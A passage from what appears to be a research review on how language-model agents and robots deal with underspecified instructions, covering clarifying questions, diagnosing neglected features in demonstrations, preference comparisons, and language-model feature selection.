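Without such a framework, language models rarely ask questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analyses 5,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant and finds that over half lacked critical information. Models with 8 billion to over 120 billion parameters asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models weren't clearly better.

Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, differ more in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user and ran each 100 times on office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Some gaps in the benchmark are harmless, so the ideal rate may be below 100%. But on average the first question came 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's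 run and 50% through Claude's, by which point an agent could already have acted on a wrong assumption.

Agents that ask more questions don't necessarily ask better ones. *LHAW* (2026) used a language model to judge the questions that agents asked on its tasks. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, the rate of asking for too little rose from 26% to 48% in tasks that failed. Agents also often packed several questions into one. Newer models have since been released, so current rates may differ.

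According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, so part of the problem may be habit. Models can also fail to work out what they need to know. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) took problems in logic, planning and school mathematics, removed one necessary fact from each, and tested whether models could identify the question that would recover it. Models had difficulty with this even when they could solve the complete problem.

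Telling a model to ask more doesn't solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either questioned every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They train models with one reward for asking only when a query is ambiguous and another for asking something useful. The second compares how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply:

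gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Unlike expected information gain, measuring this gain requires knowing the correct answer, so it works for training but can't guide a robot in a home.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) choose questions directly by expected information gain in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. The model considers a range of solutions that fit the request, and the method picks the question that best separates them. This worked better than having the model reason only about possible questions. The "Be careful" example uses the same principle, but with possible concerns instead of possible solutions.

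*Ambig-SWE* (2025) studies interactive agents on underspecified software engineering tasks. In the same field, *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each type of missing information affects success and uses the results to train models to ask questions. This is closer to measuring the value of asking a question than the number of bits the answer provides, because missing information that doesn't affect the outcome isn't worth asking about.

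These benchmarks mostly test omissions of details that the user already knows. *When and What to Ask* (2026), for example, hides part of a complete question, and a language model playing the user reveals only what the tested model asks for. Real users may never have thought about the missing detail.

### Finding what the demonstrations taught badly

A robot that has already seen demonstrations can use them to decide what to ask about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues base a method called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying on their idea that neglected features vary widely.

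The robot first measures each feature's variance across the demonstrations. How large a variance must be to count as large depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate people who control that feature and people who ignore it, and record how much it varies for each group. Suppose the typical variance in the distance to the laptop is 0.01 for people who control it and 0.04 for people who don't, and the owner's ten demonstrations have a variance of 0.035. By a standard chi-squared calculation, that variance is about 260 times as likely if the owner wasn't controlling the distance. For every possible set of neglected features, the robot multiplies such likelihoods across all the features, and it then picks the most probable set.

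The variance can be wide both for a laptop that the owner neglected and for an apple that doesn't matter. To avoid asking about irrelevant features like the apple, the robot first has GPT-5.2 judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. But GPT-5.2 is prompted to reject features whose relevance is unclear, which is when a question would be most useful. An owner who dislikes having hot drinks carried behind their chair would probably never be asked about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead name the uncertain features and ask whether they matter.

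Once the robot has found a neglected feature, it names the feature and requests new demonstrations. The user study in the previous section tested this step. In some trials, the robot showed its current behaviour instead of naming a feature. Showing its behaviour was no better than giving no guidance, and participants often misidentified what the robot had got wrong.

### Comparisons aimed at the gaps

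Someone who has trouble controlling four things at once may find it easier to choose between two finished trajectories. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues therefore replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot uses the same diagnosis to set its prior, which is its belief about the weights before the first comparison:

- Features that the demonstrations taught well keep their estimated weights and the uncertainty around them.
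- Neglected features get a flat prior, which treats every weight as equally plausible.
- Irrelevant features get a prior concentrated near zero.

To see why the flat prior helps, suppose careless demonstrations have left the robot with an estimate of −0.1 for the laptop weight and a precision of 25, when the true weight is −0.9. Treat each answer as a measurement of −0.9 with a precision of 4. After one answer, the estimate is (25 × (−0.1) + 4 × (−0.9)) / 29 = −0.21, and it takes about six answers to get halfway to the truth. With a flat prior, the first answer moves the estimate straight to −0.9. (A real comparison is less informative than this, since it shows only which trajectory the person prefers.)

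To identify irrelevant features, the robot asks GPT-5.2 the relevance question ten times for each feature. If most of the answers are "irrelevant", the robot pulls the feature's weight towards zero. The strength of the pull is the share of "irrelevant" answers multiplied by the median precision of the well-taught weights, so six such answers out of ten produce a pull 60% as strong as ten would.

The robot then picks comparisons by expected information gain. Most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so it tends to choose pairs of trajectories that differ in them. It can also add a sentence that names a feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks the person to focus on it. It then assumes that the answer depends only on that feature.

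Merker and colleagues simulated two scenes, one with coffee and one with a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. They tested 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The new prior beat the standard method, which starts from the demonstrations as they are, by 13.0% on average after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, which the abstract reports as "up to 30.8%", came from a single case after four comparisons, in the stove scene with demonstrations that had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

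The diagnosis can also do harm, because a robot that wrongly decides the owner neglected a feature discards a good estimate and has to use comparisons to recover it.

The added sentence had mixed results in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, it helped at first, but performance declined with further comparisons. The method limits the overall size of the weights, so as the weight on the named feature grew, the others shrank. The answers didn't show how to balance the weights, because the simulated person had looked at only one feature.

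### What people did with the comparisons

Another 12 people then answered comparisons for the coffee task in four versions, with or without the new prior and with or without the sentence. In each version, they judged ten pairs of animated trajectories for the case where the earlier demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten for the case where the demonstrations had neglected the person. The prior and the sentence each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001 for both). Each helped about as much as the other on its own, and using both worked best.

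The sentence also made the comparisons easier to answer and their purpose clearer. Average workload was about 17 out of 100 with the sentence and 25 without it. But participants didn't significantly prefer it. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing all the features. If someone who is still weighing the other features rejects a trajectory because the cup tilts, a robot that has just asked about the laptop will draw the wrong conclusion about laptops.

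Comparisons were much less physically demanding than guiding the arm by hand was for participants in the earlier study (3.8 versus 31.7 out of 100), but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

These results come from favourable conditions. A program gave the original demonstrations, and the robot always received the correct list of neglected features. The researchers also told participants all four goals and repeated them before each version. The study therefore shows that asking about the right features recovers a preference that a person has in mind, but not whether the robot would have identified those features by itself.

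### Can a question create a concern?

A robot's question about a phone may make someone worry about it when they had never thought about it before. Li and colleagues looked for this kind of effect in their elicitation experiments. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" answers from people who had talked to GPT-4 with the share from people who had only written a prompt. The shares were similar, so Li and colleagues concluded that the questions didn't shift people's preferences.

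This comparison could miss many effects of the questions, because the groups had only about 20 to 30 people for each method and domain, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. The test cases also brought up concerns themselves, since anyone asked to judge a theft from a large corporation has to think about whether the victim's size matters, even if no chatbot mentioned it. Participants did report that the questions raised issues they hadn't considered, more so for the loaf of bread and the email addresses than for the articles.

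The evidence that questions redirect attention is clearer. When Merker and colleagues' robot named one neglected feature, the new demonstrations varied more in the features it hadn't named. People seem to have been less careful about those, although the researchers had just reminded them of all four goals. For example, a robot that asks about a laptop may get a worse demonstration of how to behave around people.

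Raising a new concern is sometimes acceptable. An owner who has never imagined a cup on a stack of paper can still answer at once if the robot asks, "May I put this on your papers?" The answer is the owner's own view, even if they first formed it when the robot asked.

A polite owner asked "Should I keep the cup away from the apple?" may well say yes, because agreeing doesn't require giving anything up. The robot can check by offering a choice that involves a tradeoff, such as a path of length 1.0 that passes the apple or one of length 1.4 that avoids it. An owner who picks the short path has shown that the apple matters little, whatever they said before. A more open question, such as "Is there anything here I should be careful with?", doesn't suggest a particular object, but it is also less likely to make the owner think of the papers.

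## How reliable model-proposed features are

A language model might name the stack of paper as something to protect even if the owner didn't think of it. Measuring how often models do this requires a list of the features that matter, written by someone who neither wrote the model's prompt nor saw its answer. The list must also include concerns that people left out of their instructions but would confirm if asked. Otherwise, a model that only repeats the instructions would get a perfect score.

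A test should also report precision and recall separately. Suppose an owner cares about four features. One model proposes eight features, including all four, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Another proposes only two, both correct, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Both have an F1 score of 0.67, but the first list is much more useful to a robot, because a missing feature is worse than an irrelevant one.

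Even recall penalizes omitting the laptop feature and omitting a preference for the left side of the table equally, so a test should also measure how the robot behaves with the proposed features in new scenes. In scenes the robot has already seen, one feature can substitute for another, as the laptop did for the phone when the two overlapped.

### Choosing variables by name

Outside robotics, researchers have given language models the similar task of choosing which columns in a data table best predict an outcome. For example, a model might be asked which columns in a hospital's table of patients, such as blood pressure or weight, best predict heart failure. The model can choose using only the column names, and researchers can then check its choices against the data.

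Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, tried this with GPT-3. They described the task, gave the name and a short description of one variable, and had the model answer Y if the variable was important and N if it wasn't. Each variable's score was:

score = log P(Y) − log P(N)

They kept the variables that scored above a threshold. In one experiment, they mixed the columns of two unrelated datasets, so they knew which columns didn't belong. GPT-3 separated three pairs of datasets perfectly, including house prices and wine quality. In a fourth pair, it kept age and gender from an income survey when choosing variables for diagnosing breast cancer. Both would be reasonable to consider in a diagnosis, but these ages and genders were those of the survey respondents, not the patients. GPT-4 Turbo's radish for the soup was similarly plausible in general but wrong in that case.

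Choi and colleagues also ran an early test in which the reward omitted a concern. A simulated robot had to reach a goal on an island, and its reward didn't penalise it for entering the water. They had GPT-3 judge whether each distance from the water was good, neutral or bad, and added the judgments to the reward. During training, the robot entered the water 2,917 times on average, compared with 8,278 times without the judgments. However, the prompt stated that the robot was not waterproof, so the researchers had already named the concern and GPT-3 only had to apply it.

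Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *LLM-Select*. Their simplest method asks a model to rate the importance of one variable at a time, from 0 to 1. On 14 small datasets, they trained linear models on the top 30% of variables. GPT-4's choices worked about as well as those of the lasso and other statistical methods, although GPT-4 never saw the data. It was also competitive on seven larger datasets, including hospital records, with about 3,000 features each. Li, Tan and Liu (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection*, similarly favoured having the model select variables from their descriptions over having it analyse sample values.

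Jeong and colleagues call their result counterintuitive because two datasets with identical column names can contain completely different patterns. For a robot, the two datasets could come from two owners with the same furniture but different preferences. A model given only the object names would propose the same features for both owners. General knowledge works well for a table of thousands of patients because the table describes what is true of patients on average. A robot has to learn what matters to one owner, which is harder to guess.

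### When the names are on the wrong columns

More recent results are less favourable. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, 2026) compared language models with statistical methods on three classification and three regression datasets. The language models received column names and summaries such as averages and ranges. The statistical methods could also use how each column related to the outcome. In this table, an R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

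| Who chose the columns | Columns kept | Classification (AUC) | Regression (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all columns) | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| Statistical method (XGBoost importance) | 49% | 0.897 | 0.689 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |

On a dataset of student performance, the columns that Qwen chose gave an R² of −0.04, which is worse than guessing the average. All the columns together gave 0.31, so Qwen had evidently left out important ones.

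Qwen's shorter lists don't fully explain its low scores. Memar and colleagues also limited the statistical methods to about a third of the columns and let them use only the training rows. XGBoost importance still scored 0.890 and 0.646, compared with 0.799 and 0.596 for a version of Qwen that the researchers had trained to select features.

These findings are compatible with the GPT-4 results, since Qwen2.5-7B is a small model. The smallest model in Jeong and colleagues' study also did little better than random selection on one dataset. Llama-3.3-70B came close to the statistical methods, though it kept more columns. Both Qwen and Llama are much weaker than the strongest models available in 2026.

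To test what Qwen's choices depended on, Memar and colleagues then ran it with the real column names, with meaningless names, and with the real names shuffled so that every name was on the wrong column. Qwen chose the same number of columns each time. On the regression datasets, the average R² was 0.56 with real names, 0.36 with meaningless names and 0.40 with shuffled ones. The differences on the classification datasets were much smaller.

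For house prices, shuffling lowered the R² from 0.89 to 0.54. Of all the names Qwen chose with either version of the table, 36% appeared in both selections, but the selections had no actual column in common. Qwen kept following the names even though the summaries stayed with their columns and would often have revealed the mismatch. For example, a column labelled as the year a house was built might have contained only values from 0 to 3.

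A robot could have the same problem if a feature's name doesn't match what its code computes. A model that selected features by name would probably have kept Eureka's "angular velocity penalty", even though the penalty almost vanished at high speeds.

### Has the model already seen the answers?

Many of these datasets are famous, so a model may remember a table, or articles that analyse it, instead of working out which variables matter. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables word for word. It also criticises five studies of language models and tables for not checking whether the models had seen the data in training.

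Meaningful column names make the problem worse, because they can prompt a model to recall a table. Memar and colleagues hid the dataset and outcome names, but a model may still recognise a well-known table from its columns. Replacing the column names with meaningless ones prevents the model from using either its general knowledge or its memory of the table, so the drop in performance doesn't show which one had been helping.

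Checking whether a model can recite a table isn't enough to rule out contamination either. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), models almost never reproduced values from Adult, a well-known income dataset that Memar and colleagues also used, but the paper's other tests indicated contamination.

A stronger safeguard is to use data that the model can't have seen. Four of Jeong and colleagues' small datasets came out after the models' training cutoff. GPT-4's choices beat the best statistical method on one of these, about YouTube, and matched it on another, about basketball, so memorised tables can't explain all of GPT-4's success.

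Robot experiments could have a similar problem. Published papers have used coffee and a laptop as an example since at least 2020, so a newer model may have learned from those papers that the laptop is the right answer. A scene with less familiar hazards would be a fairer test.

### Letting the data overrule the model

*LLM-Lasso*, by Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), combines a model's opinions with data. The ordinary lasso penalises all variables equally, but LLM-Lasso gives each one its own penalty:

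minimise: prediction error + λ × (w₁|β₁| + w₂|β₂| + …)

Here β (beta) is a variable's weight in the prediction, and *w* is its penalty. The language model gives each variable a number *v*, which is higher for variables that seem less relevant, and the penalty is:

w = v^η

The exponent η (eta) controls how strongly the language model's judgments affect the penalties. Suppose *v* is 1 for a gene that seems relevant to a cancer and 3 for one that doesn't. With η at 0, both penalties are 1, so the method is the ordinary lasso. With η at 1 the penalties are 1 and 3, and with η at 2 they are 1 and 9. LLM-Lasso tries several values and keeps the one that gives the best predictions on data held back from training (cross-validation).

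Zhang and colleagues tested LLM-Lasso on unpublished lymphoma data. To see what happens when the language model fails, they replaced the names of 800 of the 1,592 genes with random strings. GPT-4o invented reasons why genes with these made-up names mattered. Choosing genes by GPT-4o's scores alone gave worse predictions than choosing them at random, while LLM-Lasso did about as well as the ordinary lasso. With the real names, LLM-Lasso did better than the lasso.

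According to its abstract, LLM-Lasso can never perform worse than the lasso, but this guarantee applies only to cross-validation error, not to error on new patients. With little data, a bad set of penalties can do well in cross-validation by luck, and *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) warns that this can lead to too much reliance on the language model. Its method turns the model's scores into starting probabilities that each variable matters. In simulations, the method still performed well when the scores were misleading.

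Other combinations also look promising. Đukić and Sretenović (2025), in *Feature Selection in the Age of Large Language Models*, found that combining DeepSeek-R1's choices with statistical methods gave the best or nearly the best results. *An LLM-in-the-loop RL Framework for Bioinformatics Feature Selection* (2026) uses a language model to help choose features and to review the choices. On one dataset with 19 features, accuracy was 76.7% with this method, 71.6% without a language model, and 69.0% with only the reviewer removed, so the model's unreviewed suggestions may have lowered accuracy there.

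Masked IRL could similarly choose the masking loss strength that gives the best predictions on demonstrations it hasn't trained on, instead of fixing the strength in advance. But a household robot may have too few demonstrations for this to work well.

### Requirements that prompts leave out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) directly studied instructions with something missing, a problem that doesn't arise in predicting cancer or house prices. It looked at prompts developers write for language-model applications, such as a travel adviser. A developer might set the adviser's tone and tell it not to make bookings, but forget to tell it to mention visas.

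Yang and colleagues used three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected possible requirements from existing prompts and used GPT-4o to generate others by listing possible failures and analyzing smaller models' mistakes. Three people then marked the requirements they considered important. For each task, the researchers kept 20 that at least one person had marked.

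The researchers wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements. Each requirement appeared in some prompts but not others, so they could compare how often models met it when it was stated and when it was omitted. Simple programs or another language model checked the outputs, and the language model's judgments agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

Across Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the prompt omitted it. For one requirement, the drop was 93.1%. Yang and colleagues counted a model as able to guess an omitted requirement if at least 98% of its outputs met it:

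| Omitted requirements | Guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| Found in existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |

Format requirements, such as starting with a summary, apply to almost every answer, and Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to follow them by default. Conditional requirements, such as warning a traveller about the weather, matter only in certain situations. Keeping coffee away from a laptop is also conditional, because it matters only when a laptop is nearby. If feature proposals follow the same pattern, models will be worst at guessing the kind of concern a robot most needs to know about.

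The 41.1% is an average over requirements, not users. If a user left out five requirements and the model's guesses were independent, it would reliably meet all five only about 1% of the time. The guesses probably aren't independent, but the chance of missing at least one requirement still grows with the number omitted.

GPT-4o could name more concerns than models acted on by default. It proposed many of the requirements, and people agreed that those in the final list were important. Models guessed 65.2% of the requirements found in existing prompts but 41.1% of all requirements, so they must have guessed less than 41.1% of those that came only from GPT-4o's suggestions. Asking a model what could go wrong may therefore bring up concerns it would otherwise ignore. A robot could ask this before it makes a relevance mask, then use demonstrations to learn which concerns matter to its owner.

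### Defaults that change without warning

Even when a model's default suits the user, it may change when the rest of the prompt does. How often models met an omitted requirement varied with which other requirements appeared in the prompt. The standard deviation of this rate across prompts was 8.9 percentage points, more than twice as large as for stated requirements. In an analysis that controlled for conflicts between requirements, it was 7.9 points for omitted requirements and 0.8 for stated ones.

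Updating a model caused similar problems. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. In 5.9% of cases where a requirement was omitted, performance on it fell by more than 20% after an update. Such drops were nearly twice as common as when the requirement was stated. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. A robot's owner could face the same problem if a software update made the robot stop treating phones as fragile.

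A more capable model can still be worse for a particular user. o3-mini guessed 44.7% of omitted requirements, more than Llama-3.3-70B, but it may have missed some that Llama guessed. LGA and ALGAE used GPT-4 and FLEX used GPT-4o, so their results may not apply to current models, even if those models are better on average. Researchers should repeat the experiments for each new model.

Models can miss requirements even when the prompt lists them all. They met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated one at a time, but when it stated 19 at once, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models also missed some that didn't conflict.

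Yang and colleagues therefore tried to find which requirements a prompt needs to state. One method represents each possible prompt as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each requirement to include, and searches for the list that leads the model to meet the most requirements overall. The list is like a relevance mask, except that a zero means "no need to say this" instead of "this doesn't matter". Compared with prompts that stated 19 requirements, the method improved performance by 3.8% on average and shortened prompts by more than 40%. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, with little improvement in travel advice. The search also needs a full list of requirements to start from and can't find any that are missing from it.

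Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write the list of requirements and also tested it, which could have made its guesses look better. They used artificial prompts and didn't study developers at work. The 41.1% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of a real person's unstated wishes that a model would guess.

### Which omissions a feature set inherits

Whether the feature set inherits an omission depends on why the person left something out.

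When the wording is visibly incomplete, as in "Stay away", the feature set usually includes too many features, as GPT-4o's masks did. The main danger is that the model fills in the wrong object.

Language models are most reliable at proposing features that reflect concerns almost everyone shares. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 could name most household preferences about handling and storage without seeing any behaviour. But the prompt has to let the model use its common-sense knowledge. LGA's question about the target object didn't, so any omission there would come from the prompt's design, not from a lack of that knowledge.

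Personal preferences are harder for models to identify. Without demonstrations, GPT-5.5 could rarely name the order in which people like to do things, and PLGA's guesses about personal preferences didn't help. If an owner dislikes having hot drinks carried behind their chair and doesn't say so, the feature set will probably omit that preference, and even a better model won't be able to infer it from the instruction alone.

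If the owner has never thought of a problem, a language model may be the only source that can raise it before something goes wrong. GPT-4o suggested requirements that people then recognised as important, which is encouraging, but those were requirements for text. In the ALGAE and FLEX experiments, a demonstration or a correction always pointed to the missing feature, so they don't show whether a model would warn an owner about the stack of paper without that evidence.

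### Common sense or an average person's concerns

On an optimistic view, common sense can fill most of these gaps. *LaMPP* (2023) expresses this idea with Bayes' rule, using a language model to supply the prior. For a coffee robot, the prior might assign a high probability to "coffee should stay away from electronics" and a low one to "coffee should stay away from bowls". The robot then needs far fewer demonstrations than if it treated every object as equally likely to matter.

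One objection is that the model fills in what the owner left unsaid with the concerns of an average person. The shuffled columns partly support this, because Qwen chose what usually matters for something with that name, whatever the data contained. That average may also not represent everyone. Choi and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues warn that models can pass on biases from their training data, and Yang and colleagues attribute defaults to each model's later training, which reflects its developer's choices. A model might assume that food should never go on the floor, which would be wrong in a home where the family eats sitting on a mat. The tests of LGA, ALGAE and FLEX didn't compare the models' defaults with the habits of different groups of people.

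Both views can be correct because they measure success differently. Common sense can fill most gaps in a feature set and still leave it incomplete for most owners. Suppose there are ten unusual concerns, each shared by 10% of owners, and that having one doesn't change the chance of having another. A model that leaves out all ten is right about each one for 90% of owners, but 65% of owners have at least one concern that it missed.

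The harm this does depends on how the robot uses the model's answer. An unnecessary laptop feature does little harm if the robot learns the weights from demonstrations. The harm is greater if the model also sets the weights. It is also greater if the robot treats the list as complete, because the robot then assumes that its owner is as indifferent to hot drinks behind a chair as the average person.

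The optimistic view is therefore more convincing for adding features than for removing them. A model has good grounds for adding the laptop when an instruction doesn't mention it, but much weaker grounds for ruling out the chair, because the owner's preference may not appear in anything the model has read.

### Small scenes and invented owners

Most robot experiments can't show how often models miss an unstated concern, because the researchers usually decided which features mattered. The "true" lists therefore contain only concerns the researchers had thought of. A model can match such a list perfectly and still miss something a real owner would object to.

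Simulated owners have the same limitation, as do real participants whose preferences the researchers assigned. If a simulated owner's preferences are programmed to depend on four features, there is no fifth feature for it to forget or to discover after watching the robot.

The scenes are also small, which makes the models look more precise than they would be in a home. Suppose a model finds all four relevant features and wrongly keeps 5% of the irrelevant ones. In a scene with four irrelevant features, it keeps 0.2 of them on average, so its precision is about 0.95. In a kitchen with 200 irrelevant features, it keeps 10 on average, and its precision falls to about 0.29 at the same error rate. More candidates could also reduce recall if the model overlooks items in a long list.

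A better experiment would record what people ask a robot to do, have a language model propose features from those requests, and then let the same people watch the robot work for several weeks. Their objections would form a list of concerns that neither the researchers nor the model had written. The researchers could then calculate the model's recall separately for concerns people had mentioned in their requests and for those that came up only later. Asking people for a complete list at the start wouldn't be enough, since participants in Li and colleagues' elicitation study rated their own prompts as much less complete after seeing test cases.
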